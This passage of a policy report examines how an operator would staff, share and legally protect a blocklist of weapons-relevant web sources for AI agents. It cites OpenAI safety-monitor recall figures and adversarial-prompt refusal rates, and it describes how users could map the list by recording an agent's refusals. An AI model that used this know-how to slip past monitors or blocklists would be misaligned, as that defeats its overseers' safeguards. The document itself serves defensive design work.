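Arnold and his colleagues instead spend their time following particular criminal groups, watching how those groups change their methods after a listing, and looking for oddities such as the same city district turning up repeatedly in records. According to Spamhaus' *Protecting users since 1998*, Spamhaus also still has a team that investigates entries for its oldest list, an IP address blocklist dating from 2001. In dotmagazine's *Real-Time Threat Intelligence in an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026), chief executive Carel Bitter says human expertise remains critical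 however much the company automates. He has a service to sell, but his investigators' account of their work supports his claim.

### A list on which people judge every entry

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, is a closer model for a list that needs trained judgement. Its URL list contains only addresses whose content its analysts have assessed as criminal under UK law. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the IWF assessed 451,210 reports in the year, or about 1,236 a day. Analysts confirmed 311,610 of them, so nearly a third led to no finding.

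The Internet Watch Foundation's list is small and changes quickly. In 2025 it held 6,923 addresses on an average day, and the foundation added an average of 1,212 a day, so each entry stayed for about six days on average. But each of the year's 260,699 different addresses spent an average of about ten days on the list in total, which suggests that many returned after removal.

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Dynamic Lists*, staff recheck the list every day, remove cleaned addresses the same day and issue updates twice a day. Members must refresh their copies at least once every 24 hours. Each entry specifies whether to block a single page or a whole domain, so that members don't block an entire website because of one image.

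A list of technical sources would gain fewer entries each day, but they would stay on it for years, so rechecking would be a larger share of the work. The operator would also have to write its own standard and train reviewers to apply it consistently, because it would have no equivalent of the court-tested legal definition that IWF analysts use.

The IWF requires its analysts to attend regular counselling because their job is to look at images of abuse. Weapons-relevant documents are less distressing, but reviewers gradually learn what is in them, so the operator has to hire them carefully.

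### How many people a list needs

Staffing depends on how fast the operator promises to respond and how many candidates arrive. An operator who promises a decision within an hour, day or night, needs somebody on duty for all 168 hours of the week. A person with a 40-hour week who is away for seven weeks a year, including holidays, illness and training, works an average of 34.6 hours:

40 × 45/52 = 34.6 hours a week

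168 / 34.6 = 4.9 people

One seat covered around the clock therefore takes about five people. The number of candidates can demand more. Suppose 200 arrive every day, weekends included, each takes ten minutes, and a reviewer gets six productive hours out of an eight-hour shift:

200 × 10 minutes = 33.3 hours a day

33.3 / 6 = 5.6 shifts a day

5.6 × 7/5 = 7.8 people

That takes eight people, or nine allowing for leave. The person on night duty can also review candidates, so the two requirements overlap. One seat covered around the clock provides 18 productive hours, enough for 108 reviews a day. Covering two seats allows 216 reviews a day and takes about ten people, one more than the workload requires. It also means a reviewer always has a colleague to ask for a second opinion.

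The result is very sensitive to the time each review takes:

| Minutes per candidate | Hours a day for 200 candidates | People needed, including leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 9 |
| 30 | 100 | 27 |

A reviewer may need only two minutes for a page that imitates a bank, but could easily need thirty for a long technical document in a foreign language. By the same calculation, the IWF's 1,236 reports a day would need about 11 people at two minutes per report and 56 at ten minutes.

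Rechecking old entries also takes staff time. If a list has 10,000 entries and each needs five minutes twice a year, rechecking takes 1,667 hours a year, or 1.2 reviewers at about 1,350 productive hours each. If reviewers list one candidate in ten, getting a second opinion on every new listing adds 10% to the review time. Appeals, software maintenance and management require additional time.

### Which steps software can shorten

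Software already does most of the searching. Phishing and malware detectors have low error rates, but they examine so many names that the errors still create a lot of work. MANTIS, a hosting monitor built by Deniz and colleagues, wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless domains. At that rate, 300,000 harmless names a day would produce 300 false alarms, and reviewing just those at ten minutes each would take 13 or 14 people. At the same volume, the DRIFT detector for machine-made names, which wrongly flags about 3.6%, would need about 485 people.

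An operator who wants people to check every flag has to limit what the software examines. The Polish registry system, for example, covers only one country's new registrations.

Language models can shorten the investigation that follows a first discovery. PhishLumos drafts and tests search rules that an analyst would otherwise write by hand. Its 0.1% error rate reflects one mistake in 1,000 safe addresses, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%. A person would have to check the extra addresses that no security engine confirmed.

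For technical documents, a model could translate the text, find the relevant passages, compare them with the written definition and draft a reason for listing. If this cut each review from 30 minutes to ten, the team in the table would shrink from 27 people to nine. There seem to be no published error rates for this task, and those for phishing can't be used instead, because a phishing page is recognizable by its imitation of a brand and its request for a password.

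An operator can measure the errors by having people and the model judge the same documents separately. The sample must include documents that the model rejected, or nobody will notice what it misses. If the model rejects 180 of 200 candidates a day, reviewers examine the other 20 in full, along with a random 20 of the rejected ones. At 30 minutes each, this takes five to six people and gives a running estimate of how much hazardous material the model misses.

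### What 4,000 volunteers contributed

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition tried to share the work through an online workspace that anyone could join. Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded it on 19 March 2020 to publish a free blocklist of pandemic-related threats. Bouwman and Le Pochat, who joined as researchers, report that 1,500 people had signed up after a week and more than 4,000 after three months.

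The coalition admitted 738 members to its group for sharing domains, but only 47 submitted any, and ten people made 90% of the submissions. The two most active contributors drew on new registrations and certificate logs, which other operators were already watching. Activity peaked about ten days after the launch, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day.

Checking the submissions was harder than collecting them. Volunteers first checked them by hand, then the coalition's organisers automated the task with VirusTotal. If at least ten of VirusTotal's 84 domain scanners flagged a domain, it went on the list. Domains with four to nine flags went to a small group of reviewers, who probably could not keep up, and the software dropped domains with fewer than four. Only 5.14% of the domains that members shared in the group reached the blocklist, where they made up 1.23% of the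 entries. Most of the other entries came from security companies.

The threshold kept false entries rare. The researchers checked 250 newly listed sites and judged three to be legitimate. But 71% of the sites were no longer reachable, so those three were about 4% of the sites they could judge.

The threshold also made the list less focused on COVID-19. Before the coalition automated its checks in April, up to 73% of the listed domains had names related to the pandemic. Afterwards only 1.4% to 3.6% did, and the word "whatsapp" appeared in more listed names than all the pandemic terms combined. Scanners are best at detecting familiar kinds of fraud, so requiring ten of them to flag a domain excludes the new kinds that a specialised list is meant to catch.

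The list did extend protection. When they were added, 41.6% of all entries, and 74.9% of those related to COVID-19, had not yet drawn action from registries or registrars, or a browser warning from Google. Several scanners had already flagged nearly all of those domains, so the coalition mainly helped by passing existing knowledge to people who did not have it.

The higher figure also depends on what the list is compared with. Before the public resolver Quad9 adopted the list in May 2020, it already covered at least 70% of the pandemic-related names, but its coverage of the whole list was at times as low as 30%. Quad9's users therefore gained less from the specialised part of the list than from the general part, which is the opposite of the result for browser warnings.

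Bouwman and Le Pochat conclude that a larger community does not automatically pool more information, and that an open community needs a way of checking submissions that can keep up as it grows. They also suspect that having many unknown members discouraged some people from sharing sensitive findings. All three problems would be worse for a weapons-relevant source list. VirusTotal's scanners look for malware and fraud, so they would pass a hazardous technical document as harmless, and the operator would need its own qualified reviewers from the first day.

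### Who contributes, who checks and who sees the data

Sharing bodies have settled these questions differently. APWG, the association whose phishing feed supplied several studies described earlier, runs a clearing house for its members. Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation announced the broader Global Signal Exchange in October 2024 so that companies in different industries could exchange signs of fraud, such as web addresses used in scams.

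| Arrangement | Who may contribute | Who verifies | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open community feed (URLhaus) | Anyone who logs in | Mainly the contributor | Anyone who logs in, within usage limits |
| Members' clearing house (APWG) | Members | Mainly the member who reports | Members |
| Commercial licence (Spamhaus) | Its own sensors, partner networks and users | Spamhaus's software and investigators | Subscribers, and small non-commercial users free of charge |
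| Cross-industry exchange (Global Signal Exchange) | Approved organisations | Mainly the organisations that use the data | Approved organisations |
| Licensed expert list (IWF) | The public and the IWF's own analysts | The IWF's analysts | Licensed members |

Closed groups often require members to contribute data in return for access. The Cyber Threat Alliance works this way. At the time of the COVID study, 33 firms in the alliance shared their findings with each other before publishing them. Requiring contributions discourages companies from taking data without giving any, but it also shuts out people who can't supply data in bulk. A university laboratory, for example, might recognise a dangerous document at once but have no stream of data to trade.

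The Internet Watch Foundation avoids that problem by accepting reports from anyone but restricting verification and access. Its *URL List Global Deployment Audit* requires licensees to declare the countries where their servers and users are, so the foundation can track where its list goes. For a list that must not become a directory of hazardous material, this is the most suitable of the five arrangements, though it also depends most on paid experts.

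### Sharing signals about terrorist content and AI misuse

Technology companies already share signals with each other about material they do not want to circulate. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members maintain a common database of hashes. When one company finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash, and the others can search their own services for matches without receiving the video. Each company applies its own rules, so a match does not oblige it to remove the material.

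GIFCT's database first covered images and videos. In 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add PDFs such as attackers' manifestos, which makes the database the nearest precedent for technical documents. Civil liberties groups have objected that outsiders cannot inspect it, so a wrong entry can spread to many services and nobody can challenge it. A hidden list of technical sources would face the same objection. The usual remedy is to let a few independent auditors examine a random sample of entries under a confidentiality agreement.

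Tech Against Terrorism alerts platforms to addresses where its analysts have found material from designated terrorist groups. This suits small companies that cannot afford their own experts, because someone has already checked each finding.

AI developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI systems.

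A shared list of hazardous websites would be a new use for that agreement, but it would fit the purpose of warning other developers about threats. However, agents built by small companies, or on models whose weights anyone can download, would not have access to the list unless the forum's members licensed it more widely.

### Traffic-light labels

Security teams usually mark sensitive information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version dates from 2022:

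| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

An AI developer could enforce a list shared under TLP:AMBER+STRICT on its own servers but could not ship it to customers' machines. Under TLP:AMBER, the developer could also give copies to customers who need them.

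Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels depend on trust, because they aren't legally binding unless a contract makes them so. The COVID-19 coalition labelled its members' discussions TLP:GREEN, but anyone could join and nobody checked where members said they worked, so the label can't have kept many people out. The coalition held more sensitive discussions in private channels, for which it used social media profiles to check the identities of just over 100 volunteers.

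### What hashes can and cannot hide

Hashes let organisations compare entries without sending each other a readable list. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, and companies can use the list to search for copies without holding the originals. An ordinary hash would miss an altered copy, so engineers use image hashes that stay similar after resizing or light editing.

Hashing does not hide web addresses from somebody who can guess them, so two developers who want to compare their lists need a different method, called private set intersection. In one common version it works like this:

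1. Each developer scrambles its own entries with a secret key and sends them to the other.
2. Each scrambles the received entries again with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same code.
3. They compare the doubly scrambled codes and count the matches. Neither can read the entries that only the other has.

The count is also what an operator needs for a capture-recapture estimate, so the developers should compare lists before they begin to exchange leads.

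With this method, a dishonest participant can add thousands of guessed addresses to its own list and learn which of them match. Limiting the number of entries makes this harder, as does having an auditor check that each participant holds evidence for what it submitted. No protocol can make a shared list safe from a member who wants to misuse it, so the choice of members still matters more than the encryption.

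### Liability and competition

The owner of a listed site may sue the list's operator. In 2006 the American marketing company e360 won $11.7 million from Spamhaus in a US court after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. An appeals court reduced the award to $3 in 2011 because e360 had failed to prove its losses. Spamhaus won in substance, but a volunteer project could hardly afford five years of litigation.

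US law gives companies some protection from such claims when they block material they consider objectionable. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that this protection does not cover a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. The ruling allowed Enigma Software to pursue a case against its rival Malwarebytes, which had flagged Enigma's programs as unwanted.

When competitors share a list, an agreement to block a particular site can look like a boycott. It is safer to exchange evidence and let each company decide what to block, as GIFCT's members do. A written definition and an appeal process also help to show that the companies are not using the list to harm a rival. Separate decisions reduce safety, however, because a site that one developer blocks may remain open to another's agents.

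### The US information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks for companies that share data about cyber threats. Lawyers often call it CISA 2015, but it is distinct from the agency CISA. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) summarises its main benefits as protection from liability and from antitrust claims, within a voluntary framework for sharing threat indicators with the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act also covers sharing between companies.

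The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before a law of 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date. That helped companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, but they could not have known at the time that the extension would be retroactive. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised companies to keep reviewing their sharing practices in case the framework changed.

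DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, that a further stopgap keeps the protections in force until 11 December 2026. They will lapse again after that without another extension. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 and, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

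Even if the act were renewed permanently, it would probably not cover a list of weapons-relevant sources. It protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators, meaning information about attacks on computer systems. A web page with hidden instructions that take over an AI agent would plausibly qualify, but a document that explains how to make a weapon probably would not, because it does not attack a computer.

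Developers who share such a list would therefore have to rely on their contracts and on ordinary competition law. They can describe the plan to the US Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would object on antitrust grounds. A site's owner could still sue even if the department had no objection, so the sharing agreement should settle who keeps the evidence for each entry and who pays to defend that entry in court.

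## Maintaining a list of weapons-relevant sources for AI agents

AI developers already block their agents from opening some websites, but they publish little about which ones or how they keep the lists current. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names weapons-related material as a category when describing these restrictions.

### What developers disclose

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that investigates a question across many websites and writes a report. The accompanying safety report, *Deep Research System Card* (2025), lists a system-level blocklist among the tool's privacy safeguards. The blocklist was presumably meant to stop the tool from assembling profiles of private individuals. OpenAI was also working on blocking sites that contain answers to its test questions, so that the model could not raise its score by looking them up.

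OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a restriction closer to a weapons list. The system prevents ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser for its user, from visiting certain sites associated with harmful or illicit activities that OpenAI's policies prohibit. These may include weapons sites, but OpenAI names no categories. It also gives no number of entries, update interval or team size for either list.

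OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe real-time safeguards that are monitors examining conversations and the model's internal activity. Neither card mentions a list of sites in describing these safeguards, but OpenAI may still use one, since it keeps some details of its safeguards in internal reports.

*Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's guide to its browser extension, gives adult sites and known pirated content as examples of what Claude cannot open. Claude must ask permission before opening financial sites. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, the trial version blocked financial services outright, so Anthropic has since relaxed at least one category. Anthropic says it has probably not captured every site in these categories and asks users to report omissions. Adult and pirate sites are much easier to recognise than hazardous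 technical documents, so a list of such documents would probably have larger gaps.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* explains that business customers can add their own blocklist on top of the default categories. If a person types a blocked address into the browser built into Claude's desktop app, the page still loads, but Claude's tools are disabled on it. A list of weapons-relevant sources could likewise restrict what the agent reads without restricting the person.

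Developers who build their own software on these models get simpler filters. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both, and a long list can make the request fail. Google Cloud offers the same choice for the Claude models it hosts. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains, and xAI lets customers exclude domains from searches. Posit, whose software connects to several providers, warns that they don't all support the same filters.

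The filters may also fail. In a forum post titled *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, an OpenAI customer reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or about 6%. This is one user's experience, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. An older version of OpenAI's search tool does not support domain filters, so the list would have no effect in software that still uses it.

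These filters are too small to hold a weapons-relevant source list with thousands of entries, and using them would give every customer a copy of it. The developer would have to enforce the list on its own servers.

### How the problem differs from phishing

New domains so rarely host weapons-relevant material that a domain's age is almost useless as a warning sign. Nobody seems to have counted the ones that do, but suppose there are 10 among the 85 million generic domains registered in a year. A hold on all new domains would then stop about 8.5 million other domains for each relevant one. Even if there were 1,000 relevant domains, it would stop about 85,000 others for each. For ordinary abuse, where 10% to 20% of new domains are malicious, the same hold stops only four to nine harmless domains for each malicious one.

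A text classifier run on every new site would produce too many false alarms to solve this problem. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 233 domains a day, while a relevant domain would appear about once every five weeks. Searching for copies of documents already on the list gives reviewers far fewer pages to check.

Technical content also stays useful for years, so the update interval matters less, as the earlier coverage model showed. But the operator can't let entries expire after a few weeks, so the list grows every year and takes longer to review.

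Judging a document requires knowledge of the subject and a written standard. OpenAI divides biological content into three categories:

- Weaponisation help, which is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use help, which could assist vaccine research as well as an attack.
- General scientific explanations, which would not directly enable laboratory work.

The middle category is awkward for a blocklist because whether to block a page depends on who is asking. By July 2026 OpenAI had a programme giving vetted life-science organisations access to some dual-use answers that it withheld from other users. A source list could likewise have two levels, one for pages that no agent may open and one for pages that only agents working for approved researchers may open.

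A bigger objection to maintaining such a list is that hazardous knowledge isn't confined to suspicious websites. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse dangerous requests. On ten very hard biology questions that relied mainly on literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found that the agent's accurate citations and links made information in obscure publications easier to reach.

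Ten questions are a small sample, and they were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. But the result suggests that an agent can help a malicious user by finding and combining papers from reputable sites, even if each paper is harmless on its own. Blocking the scientific literature would be absurd, so the list should include only documents that are hazardous by themselves. Such a list offers little protection against an agent that assembles the same knowledge from ordinary papers.

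### Why one missed copy matters

A technical document remains available if the list misses even one copy that the agent can find. Suppose there are five copies, and the operator has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others:

chance of finding all five = 0.9^5 = 59%

The agent can therefore still reach the document 41% of the time. If the operator's chance of finding each copy rises to 98%, the agent's chance of reaching the document falls to about 10%. In practice, the chances of finding each copy are unlikely to be independent, because one good text search may find all the copies and a poor one may miss them all. The calculation still shows why an operator should look for every copy of the most hazardous documents before adding many less important ones.

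A single missed page is unlikely to be enough for someone to build a weapon. In the threat model that OpenAI developed with outside specialists, an attacker would have to use the model persistently over weeks or months. Other experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills. Other safeguards may therefore have time to catch the attacker, but nobody can take back a document the attacker has already saved.

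Removed sites often return. European police took the web infrastructure of the Islamic State's news agency offline in August 2016, June 2017 and April 2018, and its operators rebuilt it after each of the first two takedowns. Sci-Hub, a pirate library of scientific papers, lost several domains after an American court ruling in November 2017 and continued under others. Both had many followers who would look for a new address, but an obscure technical archive may have fewer. There seem to be no figures on how often such sites return or how long they take.

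### The delay before an agent can find a page

An agent usually finds pages through a search index, so a new copy is hard to reach until a crawler finds it. Google tells site owners that crawling can take from a few days to a few weeks. There seem to be no comparable public figures for the indexes that AI agents use.

This delay helps an operator who searches the same index as the agents. Suppose somebody posts a copy of a listed document on 1 June and the index adds it on 10 June. An operator who searches once a day finds the copy an average of 12 hours after agents can, however long indexing takes. An operator who uses a different search engine might find the copy a week earlier or never find it, so the agents' developer should give the operator access to its own index.

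The search tool has to apply the list too, because an agent may read a saved copy of a page without connecting to the site. OpenAI, for example, offers a search mode that uses cached web content instead of the live internet.

Users can also bypass search by giving the agent a web address. To prevent data leaks, OpenAI did not let deep research open arbitrary addresses. This restriction would also have made unindexed documents harder to reach. OpenAI's later link check, described earlier, asks the user to approve any address that isn't in its index. This protects users from malicious websites, but it won't stop someone who is looking for a hazardous document, because they will approve the address.

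### A worked maintenance plan

The following plan assumes that the list begins with 3,000 entries, covering copies of 1,000 documents, and that 20 new candidates arrive each day, two of which are added to the list. A trial of a month or two would give better estimates of all four numbers.

| Task | When | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the address, including redirects | At every fetch, before the model receives any text | The developer's gateway |
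| Add an urgent entry | Within four hours, day or night | The reviewer on call |
| Search for copies of listed documents | Daily | Software, with a reviewer for partial matches |
| Assess new candidates | Daily | Reviewers, with subject experts for difficult cases |
| Recheck every entry | Twice a year | Reviewers with subject knowledge |

The reviewer on call doesn't need to be an expert in every field, because urgent entries are provisional. Each one covers a single page and lapses after three working days unless an expert confirms it. A mistaken entry therefore blocks one page for a few days, and only for agents. With four reviewers, each would be on call one week in four. Two part-time experts in each of three fields (biology, chemistry, and nuclear and radiological weapons) would allow for holidays and second opinions.

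Software can block a complete copy of a listed document without waiting for a reviewer, because an expert has already judged the text. A page that reproduces only part of the document needs a human decision, since it could be a shortened copy or a news report or court judgment that quotes a paragraph.

The daily searches are cheap. Searching for three distinctive passages from each of 1,000 documents takes 3,000 searches a day. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so they cost $30 a day, or about $11,000 a year, plus the cost of processing the results. Searching every hour would cost about $263,000 a year and find each copy about 11.5 hours sooner on average. For most documents, the operator would do better to spend the extra money on searches in more languages or on another reviewer, but could still search hourly for the few most dangerous documents.

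Assessing candidates takes more staff time than anything else in the plan. By the earlier staffing calculation, assessing 20 candidates a day at 30 minutes each takes 2.7 people, allowing for leave, so three people can cover seven days a week. A second opinion on each of the two daily additions takes another hour a day, or about 0.3 of a person. Rechecking 3,000 entries twice a year at ten minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or 0.7 of a person. The total is about 3.7 people, not counting the part-time experts or staff for software, appeals and management.

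The number of people needed for new candidates changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Candidates a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | People, including leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 120 | 40 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 13.5 |

With five candidates a day, the operator would still need two or three reviewers to cover weekends and give second opinions. With 100 a day, or with documents that take two hours each, it would need a larger team than many AI companies could recruit from these fields. The operator would then have to narrow the definition, or let software reject the obvious mistakes and have people check a random sample of the rejections.

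Rechecking becomes a larger share of the work over time. At two additions a day, the list would hold about 6,650 entries after five years if nobody removed any. Rechecking them twice a year would take 1.6 people instead of 0.7. Automatic checks that each page still matches its saved copy would reduce this work.

A new entry takes effect within seconds because the developer's gateway queries a central list. If an agent fetches pages from a customer's computer and can't query the central list, a daily update is a reasonable minimum. The operator should also measure the daily searches against a hidden set of test copies.

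### Sharing the list with a few other developers

If five developers each followed this plan separately, they would need about 18 people to do largely the same work. One shared team would need more than four people if each developer contributed its own candidate sources, but probably far fewer than 18. The experts would also be easier to find, since six could serve all five developers.

The methods of sharing differ in how much they reveal:

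| What the group shares | What a member learns | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | Every address and the expert's reasons | A directory with a guide to its most useful parts |
| Addresses only | Every address | A directory without the guide |
| A yes-or-no lookup service | Whether a particular address is on the list | The addresses that members' agents asked about |
| Text fingerprints | Whether a page the member already has matches a listed document | A way to test documents, but no locations |
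| Overlap counts | How many entries two lists have in common | Very little |

Text fingerprints are codes computed from short runs of words in a document. They let a member recognise a copy on any domain without receiving the original or its address. If the fingerprints leaked, someone who already had a document could use them to learn that experts consider it hazardous, but this is a smaller risk than revealing where to find it. Each translation needs its own fingerprints.

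A lookup service combined with fingerprints would suit a small group best. Members would get most of the protection, while the full records stayed with the review team and its auditors. Sending the service every address would reveal a great deal about users' browsing. Members could instead send only the addresses of pages that their own software flags as related to weapons or the relevant sciences, though this would miss relevant pages that the software fails to flag.

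However developers share the list, a user can uncover entries by asking an agent to open one page after another and recording which ones it refuses. If the agent gave the same brief message for every kind of blocked page, the user could still tell that a page was blocked, but not why. Developers can also look for accounts with many refusals. OpenAI already reviews accounts more closely when they reach set risk thresholds, and repeated requests for listed pages could count towards them.

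### Checks that do not need a domain name

Developers already use monitors that check content regardless of its source. In OpenAI's two-stage system for ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier flags text about biology. A slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged text to a threat category and determines whether the user may see it. The system scans users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answers.

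OpenAI measured each stage by its recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, and its precision, the share of its flags that were correct:

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Examples representing ordinary use | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall figures suggests that the whole system would catch about 80% of hazardous content. This probably understates its performance in ordinary use, because the second test included borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. About a third of the flags on that test were wrong. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

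A newer test on different material gives better results. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its complete system caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a difficult test set. It caught 87.7% when judging prompts and 89.7% when judging the model's responses. OpenAI gave no precision figures, so it is unclear how many harmless conversations the system would block.

The three percentages also suggest that the two checks tend to miss the same cases. If they failed independently, both would miss only about 1.3% of cases (12.3% × 10.3%). The system missed 5.2%, four times as many, assuming the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it. Adding another monitor that reads the same text in a similar way may therefore help less than its score suggests.

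In an outside test, GPT-6 Astra correctly refused more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation, but also raised more false alarms. OpenAI reports that the version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The test used requests to the model rather than web pages, so it doesn't measure how well a monitor would recognise a hazardous document.

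In its independent assessment *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch doubts OpenAI's assumption that users cannot keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. Later results support some of that doubt. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with adversarial prompts and no outside monitors, the model safely refused only 10.3% of the most severe biology requests. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, refused 98.2%. The prompts came from software designed to defeat earlier models, so the 10.3% figure overstates the weakness in normal use, but it shows how badly a model's own refusals can fail against a new method.

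A domain blocklist fails in different ways from a classifier. Once an address is on the list, the gateway blocks it however the user words the prompt, so the document never reaches the model. The list can cover scanned pages that a classifier can't read properly. It can also include nuclear and radiological material, whereas OpenAI's misuse monitors cover only cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.

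Suppose a monitor misses 5.2% of the hazardous pages that agents open and a list covers 60% of those pages. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 40% of 5.2%, or about 2.1%. The combined miss rate would be higher if the documents hardest for a monitor to recognise, such as those in less common languages, were also the hardest for the operator to find.

The monitor can also supply candidates for the list. When it flags a page that an agent has fetched, the gateway can send the address to the reviewers. If an expert confirms that the page is hazardous, the gateway blocks every later request for it, including any the monitor might have missed. Many of these flags will be wrong, because hazardous pages are much rarer in real use than in OpenAI's tests. If there are more flags than the reviewers can check, they should start with pages that agents working for several different users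 have opened.
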